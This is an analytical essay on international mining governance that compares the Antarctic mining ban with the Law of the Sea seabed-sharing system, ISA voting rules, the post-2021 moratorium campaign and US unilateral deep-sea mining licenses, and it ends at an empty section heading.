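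The dispute over revenue shares explains less of the convention's collapse than Keating's letters might suggest. Claimant states had the most to lose from the convention's vague terms on revenue, but five of the seven (Britain, Norway, New Zealand, Argentina and Chile) had signed it by the end of March 1989 and did not press that complaint. In May 1989 Hawke even said that "no-one's got sovereignty there" when explaining why Australia, the largest claimant, could not list Antarctica as a World Heritage site by itself. *Averting the Battle for Antarctica* instead treats the failed mining talks as the clearest sign of how intense the rivalry over the continent is. They may well be a sign of rivalry, but the rivals had reached an agreement, and it failed for other reasons.

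The dispute over ownership did make a ban easier to agree on, though. A state that permits a mine acts like an owner, but a state can agree not to mine a place without owning it. In August 1990 Evans announced a law that would ban both Australians and foreigners from mining in the sector that Australia claims. He argued that an environmental regime was as compatible with sovereignty as a national park that a state declares on its own territory. States that reject the Australian claim could accept the same ban as a rule they had agreed to themselves, but they would have had to object if the Australian law had offered mining permits instead.

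The idea that parties converge on a ban because it stands out fits the public campaign better than the negotiation. "No mining" and "world park" were easy to understand, while the convention's supporters had to explain 67 articles, a Commission and a set of committees. Evans's appeal to the ban on military activity also relied on a precedent that every party already accepted. But the negotiators were able to agree on something complicated, as they had in 1988. Once they settled on a ban, they spent their last months on the rules for ending it, with fractions and waiting periods that do not stand out. The 50 years may be an exception, because it is a round number and Cousteau had mentioned it to the French and Australians in June 1989.

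Ease of checking does not seem to have been a motive for the ban. Neither Hawke in May 1989 nor Evans in 1990 gave easier inspection as a reason for it. Evans did make a related point about secrecy. With no exception for prospectors, every geologist in Antarctica would have to share results, so he concluded that geological research could "safely continue". The exemption for science in Article 7 relies on that conclusion.

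### The ban today, and the Russian surveys

The ban is still in force in 2026, and the parties have reaffirmed it several times. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016) reports that at their 2016 meeting in Santiago, the parties resolved to keep Article 7 as a matter of highest priority and noted the widespread belief that it expires in 2048. In 2023 they issued a similar declaration in Helsinki, which was not binding. The Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* expresses doubt that every party meant it and suggests that some merely declined to object. This is hard to tell from outside because the parties decide by consensus.

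In 2025 the United States issued an executive order to promote seabed mining, partly to secure supplies of minerals. The Strategist's *Undersea mining push could echo in Antarctica* suggests that the order may change how governments see other long-standing bans on extraction, including the Antarctic one. The order does not apply to Antarctica, and the United States remains a party to the protocol. But British ministers gave a similar warning in 1989, that a shortage elsewhere could change national interests.

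The most serious dispute is about Russian surveys. Rosgeo, the state geological company, has for many years sent the ship Akademik Alexander Karpinsky to run seismic surveys off Antarctica. In 2020 the company described the work as a way to assess the oil and gas potential of the continental shelf, which it put at about 70 billion tonnes. That figure, equivalent to some 511 billion barrels, caused alarm in Britain in May 2024, when a parliamentary committee took evidence on it. Russia has told the other parties that the surveys are scientific, and the British government told the committee it had received such assurances.

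The figure is an estimate of what might be there, based on sound waves sent through the rock, and nobody has drilled a well to test it. It is more than ten times the highest estimate for the western shelf that circulated while the Consultative Parties were negotiating, which shows how little anyone knows about Antarctic oil.

It is harder to say whether the surveys break the ban. A ship looking for oil and a ship studying how the continent broke away from its neighbors use the same equipment and record the same kind of data. The protocol does not define scientific research, so the difference lies in the purpose of the work and in what happens to the results. A survey looks like research if all its data reach other scientists, even if an oil company could use them, and like prospecting if the data stay in a state company's files. Inspectors who board the ship can confirm that it tows seismic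 gear, which Russia does not deny, but they learn little about the purpose of the survey.

No state has put a drilling rig in Antarctica to look for oil. A rig would be easy to see, so the parties can readily check the ban on mining itself. Checking the ban on prospecting is harder because it depends on how openly each state shares its science. Under the 1988 convention, a Russian survey would have been legal prospecting, and Russia could have kept the valuable data to itself.

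## The Law of the Sea system for sharing seabed minerals

In the early 1990s, while the Consultative Parties were giving up on sharing Antarctica's minerals, many of the same governments were trying to save an agreement to share the minerals of the deep seabed. They succeeded in 1994, and the agreement is still in force. The two cases are comparable because nobody was mining in either place or expected to soon. Governments argued over shares of the seabed for much longer and more openly than they had in the Antarctic talks, but they did not ban mining there.

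### Pardo's speech and the common heritage

On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, asked a committee of the General Assembly to consider international control of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. The verbatim record, the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), gives his estimates of the minerals there. Pardo said that manganese nodules, potato-shaped lumps of metal ore, covered about a fifth of the Pacific floor. Citing a book by the mining engineer John Mero, he put the copper in the Pacific nodules at 7.9 billion tons, enough for 6,000 years at the 1960 rate of consumption, compared with 40 years for known reserves on land. Mero thought companies could mine, ship and process a ton of nodules for about $28.50, and that the metal in it would be worth $40 to $100.

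Pardo feared that countries with the technology to mine the seabed would seize it. In an introduction to Pardo's *The Common Heritage* (1975), Elisabeth Mann Borgese wrote that he foresaw a race like the colonial partition of Africa. Pardo also warned that unrestricted mining would hold down the prices of metals that several countries exported. States would therefore have to settle who got the new minerals and who bore the loss when prices fell.

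In 1969 the General Assembly voted for a halt to seabed mining until there was an international regime. In December 1970 it voted 108 to none, with 14 abstentions, to declare the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, known as the Area, the "common heritage of mankind". No state could claim any part of the Area, and mining there was to benefit everyone, under rules that states still had to negotiate.

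The United States voted for the declaration but disagreed with most other states about whether it allowed mining before an international agreement was reached. *Governing the Seabed* (1982) quotes a 1979 remark by the American negotiator Elliot Richardson that some 130 countries took the declaration to mean that nobody had a right to the minerals without such an agreement. The American government held that anyone could mine, much as anyone could fish on the high seas. Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) likewise describe free access as the rule under earlier international law.

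The two sides disagreed about what would happen if the talks failed, and this affected how they saw every proposal. A country with mining companies gave something up by agreeing to pay if those companies could mine freely without a treaty, but if they could not mine at all without one, the same payment bought them the right to do so.

### One applicant, two sites

The General Assembly referred the problem to a conference on the whole law of the sea, which opened in December 1973 and lasted nine years. The two sides already had rival plans. In 1971 thirteen Latin American and Caribbean states had proposed an international mining company called the Enterprise, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Legislative History of the "Enterprise"* (2002). The industrial countries wanted an agency that would license their own companies. The compromise was the parallel system, in which companies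 and the Enterprise would both mine. Resources' *Ocean Minerals and Fisheries* attributes this compromise to the American delegation.

The parallel system became part of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982). Part XI covers the Area and sets up the International Seabed Authority (ISA), to which every party to the convention belongs. An applicant needs a party to sponsor it. It must propose an area large enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of equal estimated commercial value, and hand over its data on both. The Authority then has 45 days to choose one part to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing states, and the applicant gets the other.

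This is the rule by which one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a slice. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Divide-and-Choose* uses the seabed as an example. Suppose an applicant has found nodules worth $140 million after costs. If it divides them into parts worth $90 million and $50 million, the Authority takes the $90 million part and the applicant is left with $50 million. If it divides them evenly, it is sure of $70 million. The applicant therefore does best with an even split, and nobody else has to estimate the value of the minerals.

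But this only works if the Authority can tell a good site from a bad one, and it knows little beyond what the applicant submits. For nodules, that means maps, samples, density and metal content. Suppose the data make the two parts look equal, but the applicant knows that one has slopes where its machines will work badly, so the parts are really worth $90 million and $50 million. If the Authority picks at random, the applicant is equally likely to get either part, so on average it gets $70 million and gains nothing from its private knowledge.

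The applicant can gain by steering the choice. If it takes more of its samples from the richest patches of the worse part, that part may look better. The Authority will then reserve it, and the applicant will keep the $90 million site. The convention requires applicants to submit all their data, and the Authority may ask an independent expert to check that they have. An expert could catch an applicant that withheld a survey, but would find it harder to catch one that chose carefully where to sample.

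*Information Theoretic cutting of a cake* (2012) points out that the chooser tends to do better than the cutter in ordinary cut-and-choose. The cutter makes two pieces it values equally, and the chooser takes the one it prefers. As the chooser, the Authority loses this advantage if all its information about the two pieces comes from the cutter.

The rule also discourages exploration. An applicant that surveys both parts thoroughly before applying gives away half of the results, so it has a reason to survey just enough to qualify and do the detailed work after the Authority has chosen its part. This is a bigger problem for minerals other than nodules. Metal sulphides, which form around hot springs on the seabed, lie in small, scattered deposits that run down into the rock, and it takes a lot of drilling to judge whether two of them are equally valuable. In its rules for sulphides (2010) and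 cobalt-rich crusts (2012), the Authority therefore let applicants offer a stake in a joint venture instead of a second site.

### The other terms of the bargain

The convention divided sites to settle who could mine where. It also had detailed rules on how much miners could extract, how the Enterprise would pay for its ships, and who would run the Authority. The industrial countries later insisted on changing nearly all of these detailed rules.

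| Subject | 1982 convention | After the 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Money for the Enterprise | States lend or guarantee the cost of its first mine | No state has to pay, and the Enterprise must start with joint ventures |
| Technology | Miners must sell theirs to the Enterprise on fair terms if it cannot buy any on the open market | The Enterprise buys on the open market, and states promise to cooperate if it cannot |
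| Production | A ceiling tied to growth in world nickel demand | No ceiling, but limits on subsidies |
| Payments by miners | $1 million a year from the start of the contract; once mining begins, up to 12 percent of the value of the metal, or a smaller charge plus a share of profits | Rates in line with those for mining on land, which the Authority has yet to set |
| Votes in the Council | Two thirds, three quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | Two thirds if consensus fails, unless a majority of any one interest group objects |
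| Changes to the system | After a review conference, three quarters of the parties could bind the rest | The Council must first agree by consensus |

The production ceiling protected countries that mined the same metals on land. For the first decades, seabed mines could supply an amount of nickel equal to the growth in world demand over the five years before mining began, plus 60 percent of the growth after that. If demand grew by 20,000 tonnes a year, the ceiling in the tenth year of mining would be 100,000 plus 120,000, or 220,000 tonnes. The convention reserved 38,000 tonnes for the Enterprise and limited each mine to 46,500 tonnes, which left room for about four private mines of the largest size.

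### Why the United States refused

The United States had proposed some of these terms itself. In 1976 Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, offered to help finance the Enterprise and to accept some transfer of technology if American companies were guaranteed access to the seabed. In March 1981, two months after taking office, the Reagan administration dismissed the acting head of the American delegation and reopened the whole subject. On 30 April 1982 the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against it. Britain, West Germany and Italy were among the 17 states that abstained.

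American critics complained about the system's cost, but much of their anger was about who would control it. The Heritage Foundation's *The Law of the Sea Treaty* objected that the Authority's Assembly gave each state one vote, which left developed countries without a veto, and that the Enterprise would compete with private companies. A 1981 article on the Cato Institute website described the Authority as "a kind of supergovernment answerable to no one". Braeuninger and Koenig also use the decision-making rules to explain why the main industrial states stayed out.

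A share is worth little to a state that cannot stop the others from changing it. A mining company might spend ten years and a billion dollars before selling any metal. Under the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, a review conference would meet fifteen years after commercial mining began. If it could not agree on a new system within five years, three quarters of the parties could change the existing one for everybody. An American government satisfied with the parallel system could still have refused to join on those terms.

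The convention needed only sixty ratifications, from any states, so it could enter into force without the United States. The industrial countries that stayed out could license mining under their own laws and recognize each other's licenses. Broadus and Hoagland (1984), in *Conflict Resolution*, described two "tracks" of seabed law, one inside the convention and one outside it.

### What the 1994 Agreement changed

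By 1990 both sides had reasons to settle. Metal prices had been weak, and no company had begun commercial mining. The convention was approaching its sixtieth ratification, but nearly all the states that had ratified it were developing countries, which would have had to pay for the Authority and the Enterprise without help from the richest states. The UN Secretary-General held informal consultations on nine disputed issues, with fifteen meetings over five years, according to the International Seabed Authority's history. These led to the *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions.

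The Agreement effectively amends Part XI, though it is not called an amendment. It overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict, and under it several articles do not apply at all, including those on the production ceiling and compulsory technology transfer. It keeps the phrase "common heritage of mankind" and the reserved areas. Developing countries therefore kept the principle and the division of sites but gave up most of the money and much of the control.

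The voting rules show how far they gave way. Four interest groups in the 36-member Council vote as separate chambers: four large consumers of the metals, four of the eight largest investors in seabed mining, four large exporters, and the developing countries in the remaining seats. If consensus fails, a majority of any chamber can block a decision on substance, so three investor states can do so. If the United States joined, it would have a guaranteed seat among the consumers, because the Agreement reserves one for the state that had the largest economy when the convention entered into force in 1994.

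Applications for sites are hard to stop once the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission recommends them. The Council can then reject an application only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber, so two of the four investor states can prevent a rejection. If the Council makes no decision within the set period, normally 60 days, the application is approved automatically. Under the 1988 Antarctic convention, by contrast, a single objection would have kept an area closed.

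The law is less clear on mining than on exploration. The Council must adopt the rules for commercial mining by consensus, so one member can hold them up indefinitely. But if a state's company intends to mine, the Agreement lets that state demand that the Council finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must consider an application anyway and may have to give it provisional approval, although Greenpeace (2026) calls this possibility "highly contested". Nauru made the demand in 2021, and the deadline passed in 2023. The Council has since held that nobody should mine until there are rules.

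Germany, Italy, Japan, France and Britain joined the convention between 1994 and 1997. The United States signed the Agreement, but the Senate has never voted on it or on the convention.

### Contracts without mines

The Authority has signed about thirty exploration contracts since 2001, each lasting fifteen years, with possible extensions of up to five years. In July 2026 the Council extended three of them, for contractors from Germany, China and Nauru, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026). Many contractors are spending much less on exploration than they had planned, and they blame the lack of mining rules. By late August 2026 nobody had applied to the Authority for permission to mine, Tessnow-von Wysocki, Singh and Neumann (2026) report in *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?*.

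The parallel system has produced reserved areas, but the Enterprise has never used one. It still has only an interim director-general and no mining operation. Developing states have instead sponsored companies to explore the reserved areas, and these companies are not always the kind the negotiators intended. The contractors that Nauru and Tonga sponsor belong to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, and a Chinese state company also holds a reserved area because China counts as a developing country. A reserved area gives a small state like Nauru a site but no ships or capital, so it has to find a partner that has them. In 2026, about 80,000 square kilometers of the reserved areas also overlapped with applications that companies had made outside the system, under American law.

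The dispute over money continues. The convention requires the International Seabed Authority to share the proceeds of mining equitably among states, with particular attention to the needs of developing ones, but provides no formula. In 2020 a report for the Authority added two formulas to an earlier one and showed how to make them more or less generous to poorer countries. In a simple rule of this kind, each state's share depends on its population and on its income per head raised to a power, η, that the parties would choose. If one of two equally populous countries is four times as rich per person as the other, they receive equal amounts when η is 0. The poorer one receives two thirds when η is 0.5 and 80 percent when η is 1.

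Negotiating early, which the Antarctic parties expected to make agreement easier, does not help much here. Nobody knows how much money there will be, but every government knows its own population and income and can already work out which formula favors it. The Council must also reach consensus on what to recommend. Some members now support a common heritage fund, which would spend the money on shared purposes instead of paying it out to governments. In July 2026 Costa Rica, Brazil and several others asked for a study of all the options before mining begins, and the African Group and China wanted the Finance Committee to draft rules.

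Seabed mining may produce little revenue to share. The campaign group Oceans North told the Council about an economic model in which seabed mining costs producers on land $1.9 billion in a peak year, far more than the Authority would earn that year. The 1994 Agreement provides a fund to help developing countries with such losses, but the fund would draw on the Authority's income, and the Economic Planning Commission that would advise on it still does not exist. For now, states pay to keep the system running. The Authority's proposed budget for 2027 and 2028 was about $30.7 million, and 49 members were at least two years behind with their contributions.

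### Why the quarrel did not end in a ban

The obvious explanation for why states chose sharing in the 1970s is that they expected the minerals to be valuable. Pardo had told them that the nodules would last for thousands of years and sell for more than they cost to mine, and hardly any state would give that up to avoid a dispute. But by 1990 the prospects were poor, and the preamble of the 1994 resolution cited political and economic changes as the reason the sharing system needed revising. Antarctic minerals looked no less promising at the time, yet many of the same governments banned mining there. If low value alone led to bans, they would probably have banned seabed mining too.

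The absence of territorial claims matters more. No state claimed the Area, and the 1970 declaration ruled out future claims, so mining permits there did not raise the ownership question that made them so awkward in Antarctica. The remaining dispute, over whether the minerals were common property or open to anyone, was about money and control. States could compromise on those, and a ban would have given neither side what it wanted.

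The number and kind of states also made a ban unlikely. About 150 took part in the conference, and most had no means of mining the seabed. They stood to gain from a share of the proceeds, while a ban would have left them with only the principle. A few states that exported the same metals from mines on land had a reason to prefer no seabed mining, and Resources reported that some of them wanted very little or none. The production ceiling gave them part of what they wanted while reducing the others' gains much less than a ban would have.

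Negotiators also linked the seabed to the rest of the law of the sea. The conference dealt with fishing limits, the width of territorial waters and the right of warships to pass through straits, and the convention did not let states accept one part and reject another. The naval powers wanted free passage and the developing countries wanted a share of the seabed, so each had something to trade. This link helps to explain why the conference stuck with an elaborate sharing system for nine years. It explains less of what happened after 1983, when President Reagan announced that the United States would treat the rules on navigation as customary law, binding without the treaty. The United States could then claim free passage without accepting the seabed system.

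From then on the developing countries needed the industrial states more than the industrial states needed the convention, and this probably decided the direction of the final compromise. In 1989 the Antarctic convention lacked the signature of Australia, which wanted no mining, while the states that stayed out of the seabed system wanted easier mining. Because no mine was operating in either place, the other states could give the holdouts most of what they asked for without losing much. The result was a ban in Antarctica and a more permissive sharing agreement on the seabed.

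## The calls for a moratorium on seabed mining, 1969 and since 2021

Large groups of states have twice tried to stop seabed mining before it started. In 1969 developing countries wanted a halt until an international system was in place to give them a share of the proceeds. The present campaign has grown since 2021, and its members want a halt mainly because scientists know so little about the deep seabed and what mining would do to it. Neither campaign has won a ban, although the present one has helped to delay the first mine.

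### The halt of 1969

The UN General Assembly adopted *Question of the Reservation Exclusively for Peaceful Purposes of the Sea-Bed*, better known as resolution 2574 D, on 15 December 1969 by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions. The resolution declared that until an international regime existed, governments, companies and individuals "are bound to refrain from all activities of exploitation" on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and that no claim to any part of it would be recognized.

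Press releases that the Los Angeles law firm Nossaman, Waters, Scott, Krueger & Riordan (1969) sent to members of the American Bar Association list how each country had voted on the moratorium in committee two weeks earlier. Fifty-two countries voted in favor, nearly all from Africa, Asia and Latin America, but also Sweden and Finland. The 27 against included the United States, Britain, France, Japan, Canada, Australia, the Soviet Union and most of its Eastern European allies. Malta also voted against, although its ambassador, Arvid Pardo, had started the discussion in 1967. Its delegate objected that a halt would penalize countries that had not yet claimed any seabed.

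Most opponents complained that nobody knew where the forbidden area began. Under a 1958 convention, a coastal state's continental shelf extended to a depth of 200 meters, or further if the state could exploit the minerals there, so its outer limit moved outward as technology improved. A state that wanted to mine could avoid the halt by declaring that the site lay on its own shelf. Christopher Phillips, the American delegate, warned of a "race to grab and hold the seabed", and the Norwegian, Canadian and French delegates also thought the resolution could lead to larger claims. Coastal states did claim much more of the sea in the 1970s, but they mostly wanted fish and offshore oil, and would probably have claimed it without the resolution.

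The boundary problem was a reason to define the area first, as Britain and Japan suggested, but a weak reason to allow mining in the middle of the Pacific, which was on no country's continental shelf. Phillips's plainer reason was that a halt would hold back the technology. The United States was more willing to freeze claims than to halt mining. The U.S. State Department's *Oceans Policy*, a collection of documents from the period, summarizes a 1969 meeting at which officials and Senator Henry Jackson agreed on the need for a moratorium on seabed boundary claims. Japan also wanted to freeze claims. A freeze would have kept coastal states from taking more of the seabed while leaving companies free to mine it.

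The industrial states could ignore the resolution because the General Assembly cannot make law for its members. Phillips had pointed out before the vote that the text had no binding legal effect. These states complied more closely with the part about claims. When an American company, Deepsea Ventures, asked the State Department in 1974 to protect its exclusive claim to a field of nodules in the Pacific, the department declined.

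No company was ready to mine in 1969, so the halt mattered chiefly for the negotiations that followed. In Fearon's bargaining model, a dispute over terms ends sooner when delay harms the parties more. If the industrial states had respected the halt, each year without a treaty would have harmed them more, without harming most developing countries. The industrial states avoided that pressure by insisting that mining was open to all, and the United States wrote its position into law in 1980.

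### Nauru starts the clock

In June 2021 the Pacific island state of Nauru told the International Seabed Authority that a company it sponsors, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), intended to apply for permission to mine. NORI is a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. Under the 1994 Agreement, Nauru's notice gave the Authority's Council two years to finish its regulations for commercial mining.

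If the Council misses a deadline of this kind and a company applies, the Council must "consider and provisionally approve" the application on the basis of the convention and whatever rules it has adopted. Supporters of mining read this as a duty to approve. Opponents reply that the order to "consider" an application would be pointless if the Council had to approve it. Nobody has settled the question, because no company has applied to the Authority.

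The deadline passed in July 2023 without regulations. The Council declared that nobody should mine until they were adopted and aimed to finish them in 2025, but missed that date too. In July 2026 delegates were working on a third revision of the full draft. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, they made progress on test mining and on rules against monopolies, but not on who pays for environmental damage. They asked the Authority's staff to prepare a roadmap for the March 2027 session, with milestones for "timely adoption" but no final date. Nauru (now listed in the Authority's meetings as Naoero) complained that it had invoked the rule five years earlier to speed up the process. Malawi preferred a roadmap that depended on settling the substance of the regulations rather than on a date.

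Nauru's demand also gave opponents of mining a reason to organize. Few governments supported a moratorium when Palau and Fiji launched an alliance for one in June 2022, but by mid-2024 about thirty supported some kind of halt. Mauritius, Mozambique and the Republic of the Congo announced their support at the Authority's Assembly in July 2026, bringing the number to 46, a little over a quarter of the Authority's 172 members.

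### What the 46 countries want

The campaign counts countries that want a pause, a moratorium or a ban, which are very different requests. The mildest is a pause until the regulations exist, which the Council has endorsed. Countries disagree mainly about how much must be ready before the pause ends. The African Group wants standards for inspection and remote monitoring in place before the first mining application. Spain and Russia want the Authority to set up its Economic Planning Commission, which would advise on compensating countries that mine the same metals on land. In July 2026 the Council failed to agree even on how to elect that commission. Each added requirement makes the pause longer, even when it comes from a country outside the campaign, such as Russia.

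Other governments want a pause until the science is adequate. Madagascar and the Republic of the Congo gave that reason when they joined, and Palau's president, Surangel Whipps, told the Assembly that "where uncertainty is profound, and consequences may be irreversible, wisdom demands patience." Under this version, somebody has to decide when the evidence is good enough. Vanuatu put that problem on the Assembly's agenda in July 2026, and delegates discussed the difference between the "best available science" and "sufficient scientific evidence" without reaching consensus. If one skeptical government can always deny that the evidence is sufficient, such a moratorium comes close to a ban.

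Few governments have asked for a permanent ban. President Emmanuel Macron called for one on France's behalf in November 2022, but in 2026 the French delegation spoke of a moratorium or precautionary pause and listed conditions to be met before mining could start. Some campaigners go further. The group The Ocean and Us told the Assembly that seabed mining meets the definition of ecocide. If it does, more research would not make it acceptable.

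These governments can work together while the regulations are unfinished because they all want the same thing. If the Council adopted strict regulations, some would presumably consider their condition met, and the campaign would shrink.

### How the voting rules divide the advantage

The Authority decides on different matters by different rules, and a group that is strong under one may be weak under another.

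| Decision | What it takes | Who can stop it | Whom the rule favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt mining regulations | Consensus in the 36-member Council | Any one Council member | Governments that want a halt |
| Reject an application that the expert commission has recommended | Two thirds of the Council members voting, with a majority in each of its four chambers | Thirteen members if all 36 vote, or two of the four members in a small chamber | Companies that want to mine |
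| Adopt a general policy in the Assembly | Consensus if possible, otherwise two thirds of the members voting | More than a third of the members voting | Governments that want a halt, if they can win over enough others |

The main obstacle to the regulations is that the Council must adopt them by consensus. A government that disliked mining could hold them up alone, without admitting that it wanted a ban, because the draft always has real problems left to object to. The Assembly must also approve the regulations, but this doesn't give it a veto, because they apply provisionally once the Council adopts them.

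Once there is an application, the advantage moves to those who want mining. The Legal and Technical Commission, the Authority's expert body, has 41 members and can recommend approval by a simple majority if it cannot reach consensus, so 21 experts are enough if everyone votes. The Council then needs 24 votes to reject the application, including those of three of the four large investors in seabed mining. France and Germany, which both support a pause, won two of those four seats for the term that begins in January 2027 (the Netherlands will replace each of them for a year). They would still need the vote of a third investor, so the other two could together prevent a rejection.

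Campaigners have therefore looked to the Assembly, where all members vote together, without chambers. The convention lets the Assembly set general policies, and a policy against mining for now might influence the Commission and the Council. If all 172 members voted, such a policy would need 115 votes, but attendance is much lower. If only 87 members came, the smallest number that can hold a vote, the 46 supporters would win as long as no more than 23 voted against and the rest abstained.

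In July 2026 only 85 members came, so the Assembly could not have held a vote. Members that are two years behind with their contributions can also lose the right to vote. The 1994 Agreement is a legal obstacle as well, because it obliges the Assembly to act on the Council's recommendation in any matter that also falls within the Council's powers. Opponents could argue that a halt to mining is such a matter.

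The Assembly has so far tried to proceed by consensus, and the campaign has gained little there. In 2024 the Assembly's members could not agree to begin work on a general policy for protecting the marine environment, and in 2025 they were still divided over whether the Assembly had any role in this. In 2026 they put off a general review of the seabed system for another year. About twenty countries and the African Group said the convention requires such a review every five years and that one was long overdue. China, Japan, India and Russia wanted to finish the mining regulations first.

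### The American alternative

A company can also avoid the Authority's voting rules by seeking a license from the United States, which never joined the convention. Under the American Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) can license American companies to explore the international seabed and then permit them to mine it. The United States still holds that anyone may mine there, and UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. can mine the deep seabed without ratifying UNCLOS* gives two conditions, that miners claim no sovereignty and that they respect the rights of others.

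For decades this law was hardly used. In late March 2025, just before the Council's last day of meetings, delegates learned that the American subsidiary of The Metals Company intended to apply under it. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, warned that unilateral mining would violate international law. On 24 April President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to speed up licenses and permits for seabed mining in American waters and beyond.

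In July 2026 the United States told the Authority that it had not yet approved any application. It also argued that it had the right to approve applications, because the convention's seabed rules are a contract that binds only the states that joined. Most of the other governments that spoke disagreed, saying that no state may take any part of the Area except through the Authority.

In August, NOAA published The Metals Company's combined application for an exploration license and a mining permit, according to the company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026). NOAA has also certified an exploration application from the company, the first it has certified under the 1980 law since President Trump returned to office. Certification is a finding that an application meets the legal requirements, and the license itself comes later.

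On 30 September two conservation groups challenged the certification in court. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), NOAA had not let the public see the studies of environmental effects or the evidence that the company qualified for a license. The complaint is about procedure, so a victory would probably delay the license rather than prevent it.

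The company said on 9 November that it expected a decision on both the license and the permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Its shares rose 13 percent that morning. No decision had been reported by 5 December.

The United States has begun leasing seabed in its own waters, which raises no such dispute because international law gives every coastal state the minerals of its continental shelf. In November 2026 it held its first auction of deep-sea mineral leases, for an area off American Samoa. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reported that one company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre. The low price suggests that the company was buying an option on mining that is still a distant prospect.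 The sale has run into legal trouble under domestic law, however. *Court ruling clouds US seabed auction in South Pacific* (The Northern Miner, 2026) reported that a judge threw out the federal fisheries agency's approval of the sale shortly before it took place.

An American permit for the Area would be worth less than a lease off Samoa, because other countries might not recognize the miner's right to the metal. A miner needs processors, insurers and buyers, many of them in countries that have joined the convention, so those countries' laws could matter as much as the U.S. government's decision.

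### The cases before the Seabed Disputes Chamber

Members of the Authority have to decide how to treat companies that hold its contracts while a sister company applies to the United States, and what they must do about the metal.

In July 2025 the Council asked for an inquiry into the companies. In January 2026 Carvalho wrote to 21 contractors to ask whether they had done anything that might break their obligations, including the duty to accept the Authority's control. All of them said they had not. NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML), another subsidiary of The Metals Company, also said the request was unlawful because the Authority already had a procedure for checking on contractors.

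At the end of May the two companies asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, to suspend the inquiry. In its orders of 18 July the Chamber let the inquiry continue but told the Authority to follow due process and to explain its questions clearly enough for the companies to answer them. It also told both sides not to aggravate the dispute. These measures were provisional, and the cases are still open.

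The orders came in the middle of the Council's session, two days before the Council extended NORI's exploration contract. Greenpeace argued that the contracts help the American applications because NORI and TOML collected data under them that the American subsidiary used, and because they keep competitors out of the same areas. If that is right, The Metals Company gains from the Authority's system while preparing to mine outside it. Several European governments said that extending the contract did not limit what the Authority could do once the inquiry was over.

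On the second question, Carvalho suggested asking the Chamber for an advisory opinion. One draft question was whether the rule that nobody may appropriate the Area has become customary law, which would bind even the United States. Others concerned the members' duty not to recognize claims to the Area or to minerals from it. Russia and China supported the idea, though China proposed its own questions. Many others wanted governments to lead the process and refine the questions first. The Assembly asked Malta to coordinate work on the questions before the 2027 session. The opinion itself would not bind the United States, but it could make companies elsewhere reluctant to buy the metal.

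### Whether to finish the rules or wait

The legal argument for finishing the regulations is that the convention provides for mining. Japan called them a clear requirement of the convention, and Uganda said that their purpose is to allow mining, not to put it off indefinitely. Nauru told the Assembly that a moratorium has no basis in the convention. But the convention also requires the Authority to protect the marine environment from mining, and the Council would fail in that duty if it adopted weak regulations to save time. The convention sets no deadline for regulations unless a state invokes the two-year rule.

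Supporters of agreed regulations, most strongly China, also argue that these are the best answer to unilateral mining. The Metals Company had planned to apply to the Authority in June 2025 before it turned to the United States, so the Authority probably did lose its keenest applicant because of the delay. Regulations would not bind the United States, but they would give a company a right that 172 members recognize, which an American permit cannot do. Greenpeace instead regards a worldwide moratorium as the clearest way to isolate a company that mines unilaterally. Neither policy would stop the company unless other states also refused its metal.

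The case for waiting is that too little is known about the deep seabed, which may not recover from mining. The Authority's experts are working on limits for harms such as toxicity, but Brazil said there is not enough science to set some of them. The International Union for Conservation of Nature reported that 62 percent of the mollusk species it had assessed at hydrothermal vents are threatened with extinction because of possible mining. That figure covers the vents, where metal sulphides form, and provides little evidence about the nodule fields that companies want to mine first.

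Doubts about how much money governments would receive from seabed mining also help the campaign. A study cited by the campaign group Oceans North found that South Africa, Indonesia, the Philippines and the Democratic Republic of the Congo could each lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in taxes from mines on land. The group concluded that the Authority could not compensate such countries and still have a surplus to share. If so, governments without mining companies would be accepting environmental risk in return for almost no money. In 1969 such governments supported a halt to protect their future share, but now they have a reason to prefer no mining because that share may be small.

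Opus Oceani, an observer organization that supports finishing the regulations, answered the scientific argument for a moratorium by saying that science is never certain. This is true, but a good chance of learning something that would change the decision is enough to support the campaign's case. Suppose that mining has a 70 percent chance of a net gain of 100 and a 30 percent chance of irreversible damage and a net loss of 100. Mining now is worth 40 on average. Waiting ten years to learn the outcome, and mining only if it is good, is worth 70 percent of 100, discounted over ten years. At a discount rate of 5 percent that is about 43, so waiting is slightly better. If the answer takes fifteen years, waiting is worth about 34, which is less than mining now.

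The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a pause has to produce knowledge fairly quickly to be worth its cost. Much of the research comes from companies that hope to mine, and many of them are already spending less than planned while they wait for regulations. A pause could therefore slow the research that is supposed to end it, unless governments pay for that research. France and Portugal called for more investment in deep-sea science, but the Assembly did not commit any members to paying for it.

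### Why blocking delays mining but does not ban it

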